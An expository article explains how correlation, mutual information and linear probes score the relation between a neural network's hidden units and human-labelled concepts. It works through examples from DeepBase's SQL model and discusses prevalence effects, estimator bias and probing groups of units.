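# Correlation, mutual information and linear probes as measures of how hidden units relate to concepts

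## Units, concepts and affinity scores

Correlation, mutual information and linear probes measure how closely the internal parts of a neural network follow a concept that people have a word for, such as "verb", "dog" or "SQL keyword". Researchers use them to find out what a network has learned. Developers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down what each weight is for. Statistical scores give a first look inside with little effort. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record what its parts do, and compare the record with human annotations of the same inputs.

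A network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. A hidden unit is one scalar component of a hidden layer, such as a neuron or a convolutional channel. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input, word or pixel.

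One example is a small model from *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) that completes queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model reads a window of 100 characters and predicts the next one. It has a recurrent layer (a layer that carries information forward from character to character) with 500 units between its input and output. On held-out queries it predicts correctly 80% of the time, compared with one time in 32 for guessing. The model has therefore learned something, but its accuracy doesn't show what it learned. It may have memorized queries, learned to predict from the last few characters, or picked up bits of SQL grammar, such as the rule that table names come after FROM.

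To test the grammar idea, a program needs a concept label, or annotation, to compare with activations. The label gives every input a value that records whether, or how much, the concept is present. For the query "SELECT 1 FROM a", a label for the keyword SELECT has a 1 for each of the first six characters and a 0 for each of the other nine. The share of inputs in which the concept is present is its prevalence, written p, so p = 6/15 = 0.4. If a unit's activation averages 0.7 on the six letters of SELECT and 0.1 on the rest, its mean difference, the average with the concept present minus the average with it absent, is 0.6. The mean difference is one of the simplest affinity scores. An affinity score is any number that measures how strongly a concept label is statistically related to a unit or group of units.

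Sellam and colleagues inspected the activations of four units on the beginning of one query. One unit's activation seemed to dip on spaces, another mirrored it, and a third tended to activate inside the words FROM and "table". They call these observations guesses on a small string and point out that nobody could inspect every unit on every query this way, which is why numerical scores are useful.

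### Why a unit need not match a concept

Scoring is difficult because many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have found such neurons in brains as well as in artificial networks.

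One proposed cause is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are units, so that each concept is spread over several units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions and varied how rarely each feature occurred. To illustrate, suppose five concepts, A to E, lie at equal angles around a plane whose axes are two units, with A along the first axis. Concept B then produces activations of 0.31 and 0.95 in the two units, and concept C produces −0.81 and 0.59. The second unit responds more strongly to B than to C, so no cut-off on that unit can select C without also selecting B. Adding the two activations with weights of −0.81 and 0.59 gives 1 for C, 0.31 for its neighbours B and D, and −0.81 for A and E, so a cut-off between 0.31 and 1 isolates C. The scheme depends on sparsity, meaning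 that few concepts are present at once, because the activations of simultaneous concepts add together and make the weighted sum harder to interpret.

How much superposition occurs in large language models is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as a hypothesis there and warns that polysemantic units do not prove it. For example, a network with two concepts and two units has enough room to give each concept its own unit, but if training places the concepts at 45 degrees to the axes, both units respond to both concepts. Not every unit is polysemantic, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may keep dedicated units for its most important or frequent features and compress the rest. Affinity scores are therefore likely to show that single units track some concepts well, while other concepts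 show up only in a group of units.

### The form that the scores share

Sellam and colleagues observed that many studies of hidden units follow the same procedure and differ only in the model, the concept and the statistic. Their system, DeepBase, formalizes this procedure as a definition with three parts.

The first is a dataset D of n_d records, each a sequence of n_s symbols. A symbol may be a character, a word or a pixel. The second is a group of units U. Run over a record d, each unit u in the group yields a vector u(d) of n_s numbers, one per symbol. The third is a hypothesis function h, a piece of code that also yields n_s numbers for each record and so plays the part of the concept label. The label for SELECT above is the output of one such function. A measure l then takes all three and returns two things:

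l(U, h, D) = (one score s_u for each unit u in U, one score s_U for the whole group)

Either part may be empty. In the general version, the user supplies many groups, many hypothesis functions and several measures, and the system returns scores for every combination.

The only restriction on h is that its output has the right length. It may count characters and return whole numbers up to 100, or return the state of a small automaton after each symbol. So a label for "inside parentheses" can be 1 throughout the bracketed stretch, or 1 only at the opening and closing brackets. Sellam and colleagues generate both versions from the same parse tree. A unit that follows one version may score poorly against the other, so a low score may mean only that the analyst encoded the concept differently from the way the unit does.

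One of the two types of measure is the independent, or per-unit, measure, which compares a single unit with the label and ignores all other units. Pearson's correlation and mutual information are both of this type. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the relationship between activation and label is to a straight line. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. DeepBase also offers the difference of means and the Jaccard coefficient, which measures the overlap between the places where a unit is active and the places where the concept is present.

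A joint measure scores a group of units together. The usual one is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the concept label from the units' activations. A probe is linear if it uses a weighted sum of the activations. DeepBase's default is logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability. The group's score is the probe's F1 on held-out data, which combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Each unit's score is its coefficient in the sum. Unlike a per-unit measure such as correlation, this coefficient depends on which other units the probe includes, so the same unit gets a different coefficient when the probe is fit on the whole model instead of one layer. Mutual information can be a per-unit or a joint measure, since DeepBase includes a version for several units at once.

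### Where the three families come from

Sellam and colleagues, in describing what such a system should support, credit correlation of individual units to Karpathy and colleagues, mutual information to Morcos and colleagues, and linear models to Alain and Bengio and to Kim and colleagues. The cited papers only partly support these attributions.

The credit for correlation is the least well supported. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They then coloured the text by a memory cell's activation and picked out cells whose colours formed a pattern they could interpret. One cell's activation was high after a line break and decayed until the next. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement.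 The quotation cell kept track over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei call the work "qualitative visualization experiments", and they computed no correlation between a cell and a label. The DeepBase paper also cites the study as an example of manual visual inspection, and Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, classify it as visualization.

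*I Like the Way You Think!*, a short 2018 paper by Sellam, Lin and colleagues on the DeepBase team, describes a forerunner system named Luigi. They trained a new 128-unit network on about 6.2 million characters of Linux source code, ran it on another part of the code, and correlated every unit with dozens of automatically generated hypothesis functions for features such as brackets, keywords and nesting depth. About a dozen units stood out. Unit 53 appeared to detect comments and unit 127 parentheses; others matched curly brackets, indentation, and keywords such as "struct" and "return". This supports the general finding of 2015 that single units can follow syntax, but it does not confirm the particular cells reported then, which belonged to different networks. The statistical evidence is thin because the paper shows activations laid over the labels but gives no coefficients, and some of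 the thousands of unit-function pairs could match well by chance. Sellam and colleagues caution that correlation does not guarantee that a unit has learned the function.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) used mutual information to measure how units in image classifiers relate to classes, but only as a check on its main index, class selectivity. Class selectivity measures how much more a unit responds to its preferred class than to the others. It is the unit's average activation for the preferred class minus its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low on this index, so the paper repeated the analysis with mutual information. Both analyses used the classes that the networks had learned to output as labels, and the paper states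 that it did not examine selectivity for other features.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on hidden layers and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Their labels were the model's own target classes, and they mention other labels only as a possibility. Linear probes for concepts other than a model's target classes are slightly older. Sharkey and colleagues trace probing in language processing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues.

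*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to the description. An analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the model's activations for the two sets apart. The DeepBase paper elsewhere describes the method as logistic regression, but Kim and colleagues specify only a binary linear classifier. They use the classifier to find a direction, perpendicular to its boundary, and compute how the model's output for "zebra" changes as the activations move slightly along it.

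Of the four works, only the one by Kim and colleagues fits a statistical model to concepts other than the network's own output classes. Training directly pushes a network to represent its output classes, but not concepts such as stripes or SQL keywords, so a measure's success on the classes is weak evidence that it will work on other concepts.

### Two rankings

The full output of a per-unit measure can be laid out as a table with a row for each unit and a column for each concept. Reading down a column ranks units for one concept, for example to find which of the 500 units best follows SELECT. Reading along a row ranks concepts for one unit, for example to find what unit 97 responds to. Sajjad and colleagues call the first task neuron search and the second concept search. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding components for given roles and finding roles for given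 components.

The same score can work for one task and fail at the other. For example, if one unit's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, its mean difference is also ten times as large, although it follows the concept no better. This distorts rankings of units by mean difference. Scale doesn't affect comparisons along a row, where the unit is fixed. But the label and its prevalence do vary along a row, so a comparison between a common symbol and a keyword that appears once in a thousand queries can reflect rarity as much as fit. Probe coefficients are also hard to compare along a row, because each comes from a separate classifier fitted to a different label.

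### Present, located, used

People also ask three different things of an affinity score, often without saying which.

One question is whether a group of units contains any information about the concept. The group score addresses this, with two limitations. First, a linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio point out that later layers can never hold more information about the input than earlier ones, but their probes did better with depth because the later layers put the information in a more usable form. Second, information can be present without the network having learned anything. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small digit-recognition network cut probe error from 8% to 2% while its weights were still random.

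Another question is which units hold the information about a concept. Per-unit scores suit this question when a single unit carries the concept, but they can miss a concept spread over many units. Probe coefficients can pick up a concept that is spread out, but the answer then depends partly on which penalty the analyst applies to the coefficients. Sajjad and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty drives most coefficients to zero and so picks out a few specialized units, while an L2 penalty shares the weight among units that work as a group.

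The last question is whether the model uses the information. None of the three families of measures can answer it, because they all compare activations with labels and leave out the model's output. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to what the model does. Answering the question requires an intervention, which means changing activations inside the model to see how its output changes. One kind of intervention, ablation, sets them to zero. If a unit in the SQL model followed SELECT perfectly but had outgoing weights that were all zero, it would get a top score on both correlation and mutual information, but ablating it would not change the model's output.

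## Correlation between one unit and a concept

In the SELECT example, a unit's activation averages 0.7 on the letters of the keyword and 0.1 elsewhere, a mean difference of 0.6. Whether 0.6 is a lot depends on how much the activation varies anyway. Pearson's correlation takes that variation into account. For activations a and labels c on the same inputs,

r = cov(a, c) / (s · s_c)

Here s and s_c are the standard deviations of the activation and the label. The covariance, cov(a, c), is the average of a·c minus the product of the averages of a and c. r is 1 if the plot of activation against label is a perfect rising line and −1 if it is a perfect falling line. Adding a constant to every activation or multiplying every activation by a positive number does not change r.

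Most concept labels are binary, which simplifies the formula. A label that equals 1 on a share p of the inputs and 0 on the rest has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Let m1 and m0 be the unit's average activation with and without the concept. Its overall average is then p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0. The average of a·c is p·m1, since inputs without the concept contribute zero. So

cov(a, c) = p·m1 − p·(p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0) = p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)

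and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

r = (m1 − m0) · √(p(1 − p)) / s

Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation, but it is just Pearson's correlation for a variable with two values.

For SELECT, p = 0.4, so √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 around each of the two averages. The overall variance is then 0.2² from this scatter plus 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6² from the gap between the averages, which adds up to 0.126. So s = 0.356, and r = 0.6 × 0.49 / 0.356 = 0.83.

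### Ranking units for one concept

When an analyst ranks units for SELECT, p is the same for all of them, so ranking by correlation differs from ranking by mean difference only because correlation divides by s. This division can reverse the order of two units. Suppose another unit has a mean difference of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2 around its averages. Its mean difference is larger than the first unit's, but its correlation is only 0.28.

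Some researchers still use the plain difference. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to step-by-step reasoning. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features. They compared each feature's average activation under a prompt that asks for reasoning and one that asks for a direct answer, shortlisted the features with the largest absolute differences, and tested those by intervention. A noisy feature on such a shortlist wastes only one test, but a steady feature with small activations may be left off and never tested.

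Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, shows how much the choice of spread affects which neurons score highest for a concept. The study covers 147,456 neurons of a language model for code and 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop. A neuron's raw score is its average activation on the construct minus its average where the same word has another role, for example "for" inside a string. Wilam then divides this score by the neuron's spread on ordinary code, measured separately for 20 kinds of position in a prompt. In versions with fewer kinds of position, the top 5% of neurons for a construct had a median overlap of 0.73 to 0.87 with the original top 5%. For 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, depending on the version, using fewer kinds of position changed the top 5% more than drawing new prompts did.

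Correlation uses s, the unit's spread over the inputs the analyst chose, so its rankings probably depend on that choice. Dividing by s can also hide the size of a response. Wilam found that during training the raw response shrank for 148 constructs while the standardized response grew for 144, because the neurons' ordinary spread was shrinking. So r can rise between two checkpoints without the unit responding more strongly.

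### Ranking concepts for one unit

Each row of the table covers one unit, so s is constant within a row. Correlation adds the factor √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a concept present in half of the inputs, 0.3 for one present in 10% and about 0.1 for one present in 1%.

This factor penalizes labels that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the example of a unit that is active only on pictures of pets. Suppose its activation is 1 on pets and 0 otherwise, 5% of the pictures show pets, and half of the pets are dogs. The label "pet" gets a mean difference of 1 and a correlation of 1. The label "dog" still gets a mean difference of 0.97, because the other pets are too few to raise the average activation on the remaining pictures by much, but its correlation is only 0.70. A label that is too wide, covering all the pets and an equal number of other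 pictures, gets a mean difference of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.69. Correlation therefore penalizes errors in both directions, whereas the mean difference hardly drops when a label is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues simulated a unit that matches its concept perfectly, then deleted half of the concept's positive labels at random. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, this lowered the correlation score by 0.147 and the mean difference score by 0.0003, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

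The drawback is that the same factor lowers r for every rare concept, including those that a unit follows well. Psychologists face this problem when they compare groups of unequal size. McGrath and Meyer, in *When effect sizes disagree* (2006), contrasted r with Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which does not depend on prevalence. A table on the CBU statistics Wiki, based on their paper, adjusts the usual rules of thumb for d, so that a "large" d is 0.80 when the groups are equal but 4.02 when one group holds 99% of the cases. Both values correspond to an r of about 0.37, so to reach the same correlation, a unit must separate a concept with 1% prevalence five times as sharply as one with 50% prevalence. Babchishin and Helmus (2015) examined 109 correlations from real data on 60,415 people and found that r shrank as the split moved away from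 50%.

The penalty is useful for choosing the label that best describes a unit, but it is misleading for judging whether a network tracks a rare keyword as well as a common symbol, so d is the better choice for that comparison.

### Assumptions and ceilings

Correlation measures only the linear part of a relation. With a binary label, it compares the unit's average activation in the two groups and ignores every other difference between them, so a unit's activation can determine the label completely and still have zero correlation with it. With a graded label, a curved relation lowers the correlation. For example, if the label counts characters from 1 to 100 and the unit's activation is exactly the logarithm of the count, r is 0.90.

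Outliers can distort the correlation much more. If 100 of 1,000 inputs have the concept, and a unit outputs 1 on those and 0 on the rest, its correlation with the concept is 1. If the unit instead outputs 50 on a single input without the concept, r drops to 0.18, mostly because s is much larger.

The correlation r is also capped below 1 when the label is rare and the activation is dense, meaning that it takes many different values across ordinary inputs instead of staying near zero. Suppose a unit's activations follow a bell curve and the concept is present in exactly the 1% of inputs with the highest activations. No unit with that distribution could follow the concept better, and a cut-off would detect it without error, yet r is only 0.27. A unit that is silent on the other 99% can reach 1, so correlation favours units that are usually silent when the concept is rare.

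Finally, the correlation between one unit and a concept ignores all other units. In the earlier example of superposition, two units stored five concepts at equal angles. If exactly one concept is present at a time and all are equally common, concept C has correlations of −0.57 and 0.42 with the two units. The weighted sum that isolates C has a correlation of 0.71 with it, which is again well below 1 even though the sum detects C perfectly. Correlation also misses redundancy, since two identical units get identical scores even though the second adds no information to the first.

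### The sign

A negative r means that the unit's activation is lower when the concept is present. A unit that dips on every space is as informative as one that peaks on every space, so an analyst looking for both should rank units by the absolute value of r and use the sign to tell them apart.

The sign of the correlation matters most in networks whose activations can go well below zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate features. It describes the negative side of neuron 2801 in layer 14 with words such as "largest", "biggest" and "size". *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) leaves out negative relations. It computes how often a sparse-autoencoder feature fires on prompts with a concept, minus how often it fires on prompts without it, and links the feature to the concept only if the difference is positive. This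 loses little information when features are nearly always inactive, because their activations can hardly go lower. For example, if a unit outputs 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, and a concept present in 1% of inputs never occurs when the unit is active, r is only −0.02.

### Close relatives

Some labels have more than two classes, such as the language of a sentence. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) uses the correlation ratio to score how strongly neurons relate to languages. This ratio is the share of a neuron's variance that comes from differences between the class averages. With two classes it equals r², so it gives the strength of the correlation but not its sign.

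Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that adding a constant to a unit's activations therefore changes the cosine similarity, even though the next layer's biases could cancel the constant and leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

Spearman's correlation replaces the activations and the labels with their ranks and then applies Pearson's formula. An outlier counts only as the top rank, and any relation that always rises scores 1, including the logarithmic counter above. But ranking also gives tiny differences among inputs that barely activate the unit as much weight as differences among large activations. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that inputs that lack the concept and barely activate the unit then largely determine the score, and Spearman's correlation came last in their benchmark. The maximum score for rare labels is also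 lower. The table gives this maximum for a unit whose top activations coincide exactly with the concept.

| Prevalence | Pearson, bell-shaped activations | Spearman, no tied activations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard coefficient, requires first turning the activation into a yes-or-no value. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used it to match units in image networks with labelled concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions in the data set. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marked the regions above the threshold. The score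 is the number of pixels in both the unit's regions and the concept's, divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the data set. They counted a unit as a detector if its highest score for any concept exceeded 0.04.

Intersection over union ignores pixels outside both regions, so a rare concept's score does not depend on how many inputs contain neither the concept nor unit activity. But the fixed threshold limits the score. If a unit's regions cover 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if the unit never fires outside the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach the cut-off of 0.04. This limit explains why the cut-off is so low. It also means the measure favours concepts that cover about the same share of pixels as the unit's regions. Oikarinen and colleagues add that no single threshold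 suits all units. They also prove that intersection over union and F1 always produce the same ranking, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

Average precision needs no threshold. The analyst sorts the inputs from highest to lowest activation. For each input that contains the concept, the analyst calculates the share of inputs from the top of the list through that one that contain the concept. The score is the average of these shares. If three inputs contain the concept and they come first, second and fifth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. *PSYCHOLOGICAL CONCEPT NEURONS* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used this measure to find units in language models that respond to one of five personality traits, sorting 60 questionnaire items by each unit's activation.

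When a unit's activation is used to predict the concept label, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends only on the order of the activations, so the unit's scale and the size of an outlier don't affect it. A perfect detector scores 1 however rare the concept is. A random order scores roughly the concept's prevalence, so 0.3 is poor for a concept present in a quarter of the inputs but impressive for one present in a hundredth. A unit whose activation falls when the concept is present scores badly unless the analyst reverses the order. Oikarinen and colleagues call the measure "inverse AUPRC" when the activation predicts the label, and reserve plain "AUPRC" for when the label predicts whether the unit is active.

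### Sampling error

An r from a finite sample is an estimate. The usual confidence interval relies on Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The sampling error of z is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent inputs. A 95% interval for z is therefore z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and the hyperbolic tangent converts both ends back into correlations. For the SELECT example, with r = 0.83 and 15 characters, the interval for the correlation is 0.55 to 0.94.

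Estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.025 at 95% confidence takes about 6,150 inputs. Stronger correlations need fewer, roughly 3,500 for r = 0.5 and 800 for r = 0.8. Sellam and colleagues used the 0.025 margin in their speed tests of DeepBase, which reads data in blocks and stops once the scores are precise enough. One block held 512 records of 30 characters, or 15,360 characters, which is more than the formula requires.

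Fisher's formula assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring characters are not independent, because keyword labels come in runs and a recurrent unit carries its activation forward. If each record counted as only one independent observation, the margin after a block would be 0.087 instead of 0.025. Rare labels are also a problem. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 6,150 inputs contain about six positive cases, so m1 is an average of about six activations. Wilam avoids the formula by resampling whole families of related prompts and recomputing the score each time, but even these intervals were too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs.

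An interval for one pair also does not account for an analyst picking the best of many pairs. The DeepBase speed tests involved up to 194,560 pairs of units and labels. Even if every 95% interval were accurate, about 9,700 of them would miss the true correlation. The highest scores are the most likely to be overestimates.

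## Mutual information between units and concept labels

Unlike correlation, mutual information depends on the whole distribution of a unit's activations, so it can detect a relation even when the unit's average activation is the same with and without the concept.

In the query "SELECT 1 FROM a", suppose a unit outputs 0.5 on the letters of SELECT, 1 on the letters of FROM, 0 on the spaces and the digit, and 0.5 on the final "a". Its average is 0.5 both inside and outside SELECT, so its mean difference and correlation with the SELECT label are both zero. Its activation is still informative about the label, because a 0 or a 1 rules SELECT out and a 0.5 makes it likely.

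| Activation | Inside SELECT | Outside SELECT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The starting point for a score is the entropy of the label C,

H(C) = −Σ p(c) · log2 p(c)

which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For SELECT, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits.

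The conditional entropy H(C|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation A. In the rows for 0 and 1, no uncertainty remains. In the row for 0.5, six of seven characters belong to SELECT, which leaves 0.59 bits. That row holds 7 of the 15 characters, so H(C|A) = 7/15 × 0.59 = 0.28 bits. Mutual information is the difference:

I(A; C) = H(C) − H(C|A) = 0.97 − 0.28 = 0.69 bits

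An equivalent formula sums over the cells of the table:

I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) · log2 [ p(a, c) / (p(a) · p(c)) ]

The logarithm is positive for combinations that occur more often than they would by chance and negative for those that occur less often. The formula is symmetric, so the label carries as much information about the activation as the activation does about the label.

### What the score ignores and what limits it

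Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, note that mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. It also stays the same under any invertible transformation of either variable. In three earlier examples, the activation determined the label completely, but the correlation was below 1: the logarithmic character counter (0.90), the detector with one outlier at 50 (0.18) and the bell-shaped unit whose top 1% matched the concept (0.27). In all three, the conditional entropy of the label given the activation is zero, so mutual information is as high as possible.

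This tolerance can make the score uninformative. In the earlier example of five concepts stored in two units, the second unit has a different activation for each concept when exactly one is present: 0 for A, ±0.95 for B and E, and ±0.59 for C and D. It therefore has the maximum mutual information with each of the five concepts, and the score cannot show which one describes it best. With a little noise added, A scores highest because 0 is furthest from its neighbouring values, even though an activation of 0 means the unit is inactive when A is present.

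Mutual information also has no sign, so an analyst needs the class averages to tell whether a unit's activation falls or rises on spaces.

Since conditional entropy can't be negative, mutual information cannot exceed the label's entropy. This cap is 1 bit for a concept present in half of the inputs, 0.47 bits for one present in 10%, 0.08 for 1% and 0.01 for 0.1%. Ranking concepts for one unit by raw score is therefore misleading. A perfect detector of a concept present in 1% of inputs scores 0.08 bits, less than the 0.12 bits for a two-valued unit that agrees with a balanced label on only 70% of inputs.

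The usual remedy is to divide the mutual information by H(C), which gives the share of the label's uncertainty that the activation removes. In this example, the normalized scores are 1 and 0.12. Normalization is unnecessary when ranking units for one concept, since H(C) is the same for all of them. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) instead makes concepts comparable by ranking a neuron's mutual information with a concept among the scores of all neurons.

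Normalizing removes the cap, but the score still depends on the concept's prevalence. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of inputs with a concept and 10% of those without it. Its normalized score is 0.53 if the concept appears in 50% of inputs and 0.31 if it appears in 1%. The correlation drops further, from 0.80 to 0.26.

### Binning and its upward bias

These calculations use the true probabilities, but in practice the analyst must estimate them from N labelled inputs. If every activation is a different decimal number, a table of raw values has one input per row, so any label looks fully determined by the activation.

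Quantile binning avoids this problem. The analyst sorts the activations, divides them into bins with equal numbers of inputs, counts how often each class occurs in each bin, and applies the formula to the table of counts. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used eight bins to score single dimensions of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Their label distinguished requests for a domain name or IP address from arithmetic questions. The score, which they call information gain, is the mutual information between bin and label.

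Binned estimates are too high on average, as Kinney and Atwal point out. Even if a unit has nothing to do with a concept, the classes will not divide perfectly evenly among the bins. Any unevenness raises the estimate above zero, and nothing can push it below. For unrelated variables, the estimate multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (bins − 1)(classes − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so

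bias ≈ (bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 8 bins, 2 classes and 200 inputs, the bias is 7 × 1 / (400 × 0.693), or about 0.025 bits. One in twenty units unrelated to the concept will score above 0.05 bits. If Kadir and colleagues used 200 prompts for each of their two classes, they had 400 inputs and a bias of about 0.013 bits.

The bias adds about the same amount to every unit's score, so it hardly affects a ranking of units on one concept, although the random scatter remains. It can distort a ranking of concepts, because labels with more classes have a larger bias. On the same 200 inputs, a label with ten classes has a bias of about 0.23 bits, nine times the 0.025 bits for a binary label. Normalizing by label entropy also enlarges the bias for rare labels. A bias of 0.025 bits is 2.5% of the entropy of a balanced binary label, but 5% of the entropy of one with a prevalence of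 10%.

An analyst can subtract the formula's value, or shuffle the labels many times and subtract the average score of the shuffled data. *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination* instead uses a bootstrap correction, which draws new data sets from the observed frequencies, measures how much their entropies differ from the original data's entropy, and adjusts the estimate accordingly.

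Using fewer bins reduces the bias but discards detail. With two bins, the SELECT unit above would score at most 0.24 bits instead of 0.69, because one cut cannot separate 0.5 from both 0 and 1. Units that output zero on most inputs are also hard to bin. If 95% of a unit's activations are exactly zero, all seven boundaries between eight quantile bins fall at zero, and the program must either merge bins or split identical values arbitrarily.

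### Nearest neighbours

Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, avoids bins by measuring how densely inputs with the same label crowd together. He adapted an estimator that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004 for two continuous variables. For each input i, the procedure is as follows:

1. Among the N_i inputs with the same label as i, find the k-th nearest to i in activation, and note its distance.
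2. Count how many inputs of any label lie within that distance, including the k-th neighbour but not i itself. Call this number m.
3. Compute ψ(N) − ψ(N_i) + ψ(k) − ψ(m), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The estimate is the average over all inputs, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits.

Suppose 80 of 200 inputs have the concept, including input i. If the third-nearest neighbour of i with the concept is its sixth-nearest neighbour overall, then k = 3 and m = 6. Half of these six neighbours have the concept, compared with 40% of all inputs, so the activation of i is mildly informative. The formula gives 0.20 bits for this input. If activation and label were unrelated, m would average about 7 or 8, and the contributions from all inputs would roughly cancel. Unlike a binned estimate, this estimate can be slightly below zero.

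Ross compared binning with the nearest-neighbour method on artificial data with a three-valued label, for which he could calculate the true mutual information exactly. Binning overestimated it when each bin held few inputs and underestimated it when each held many. In data sets of 10,000 inputs, the best number per bin was about 100 for one shape of distribution and about 600 for another, and simple summaries of the data did not indicate which to use. The nearest-neighbour method was consistently accurate with a small k, and no single bin size beat it on both shapes.

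The estimator assumes continuous activations. If a unit outputs exactly zero on most inputs, the distance to the k-th neighbour is often zero, so m counts every input with zero activation and the formula returns a large negative number. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the activations breaks the ties. Stretching part of the activation scale can also change which inputs are neighbours, so the estimate is only approximately invariant under such stretching, whereas quantile bins depend only on the order of the activations.

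### Groups of units and the Gaussian estimator

The same definition of mutual information applies to a group of units if A is the list of their activations. The group's score can be lower or higher than the sum of its members' scores. Two identical units together carry no more information about a concept than one of them does. In another case, two independent on-off units are each active half the time, and the concept is present only when exactly one of them is active. Each unit alone then has zero mutual information with the concept, but the pair has 1 bit.

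Mutual information gets much harder to estimate as the group of units grows. With eight bins per unit, three units give 512 cells and five give 32,768. If there are 10,000 inputs, most inputs in the five-unit table are the only ones in their cells, so the estimate approaches the label's entropy whatever the label is. Nearest neighbours also become less useful, because in many dimensions even the closest inputs are far apart.

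Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, deal with this by assuming a shape for the distribution. They wanted to know which units of a word representation encode grammatical attributes such as tense and number. For each value of an attribute, such as past or present, they fit a multivariate Gaussian to the activations, with its own mean and covariance matrix. Bayes' rule then converts the densities and the frequencies of the values into a probability q(c|a) for each value, given the activations. On held-out words, the estimate is

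I ≥ H(C) − average of −log2 q(c|a)

where c is the correct value for each word. If the fitted probabilities are wrong, the average on the right overstates the remaining uncertainty. So, apart from sampling error, this is a lower bound on the mutual information.

The analyst can fit the Gaussian once to all units, then get the distribution for any subset by picking out the matching entries of the mean and covariance. This makes a greedy search practical. The search starts with the unit that gives the highest log-likelihood on validation data, then repeatedly adds whichever unit raises it most. Choosing 50 of the 768 units in the language model BERT this way would require training about 37,000 probes per attribute if each candidate set needed a new one. Because each value of the attribute has its own covariance, the method can also detect a concept that changes a unit's spread but not its average,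 as with the SELECT unit above. Greedy search can still miss the pair of on-off units, since neither is informative without the other.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages and found that, on average, about 35 BERT units captured most of the information they could detect about an attribute. However, activations are often not Gaussian, and the estimates for some attributes fell once enough units were added. Adding a unit cannot reduce the true mutual information, because one can always ignore the extra unit. They therefore report the highest estimate for any subset of the chosen units.

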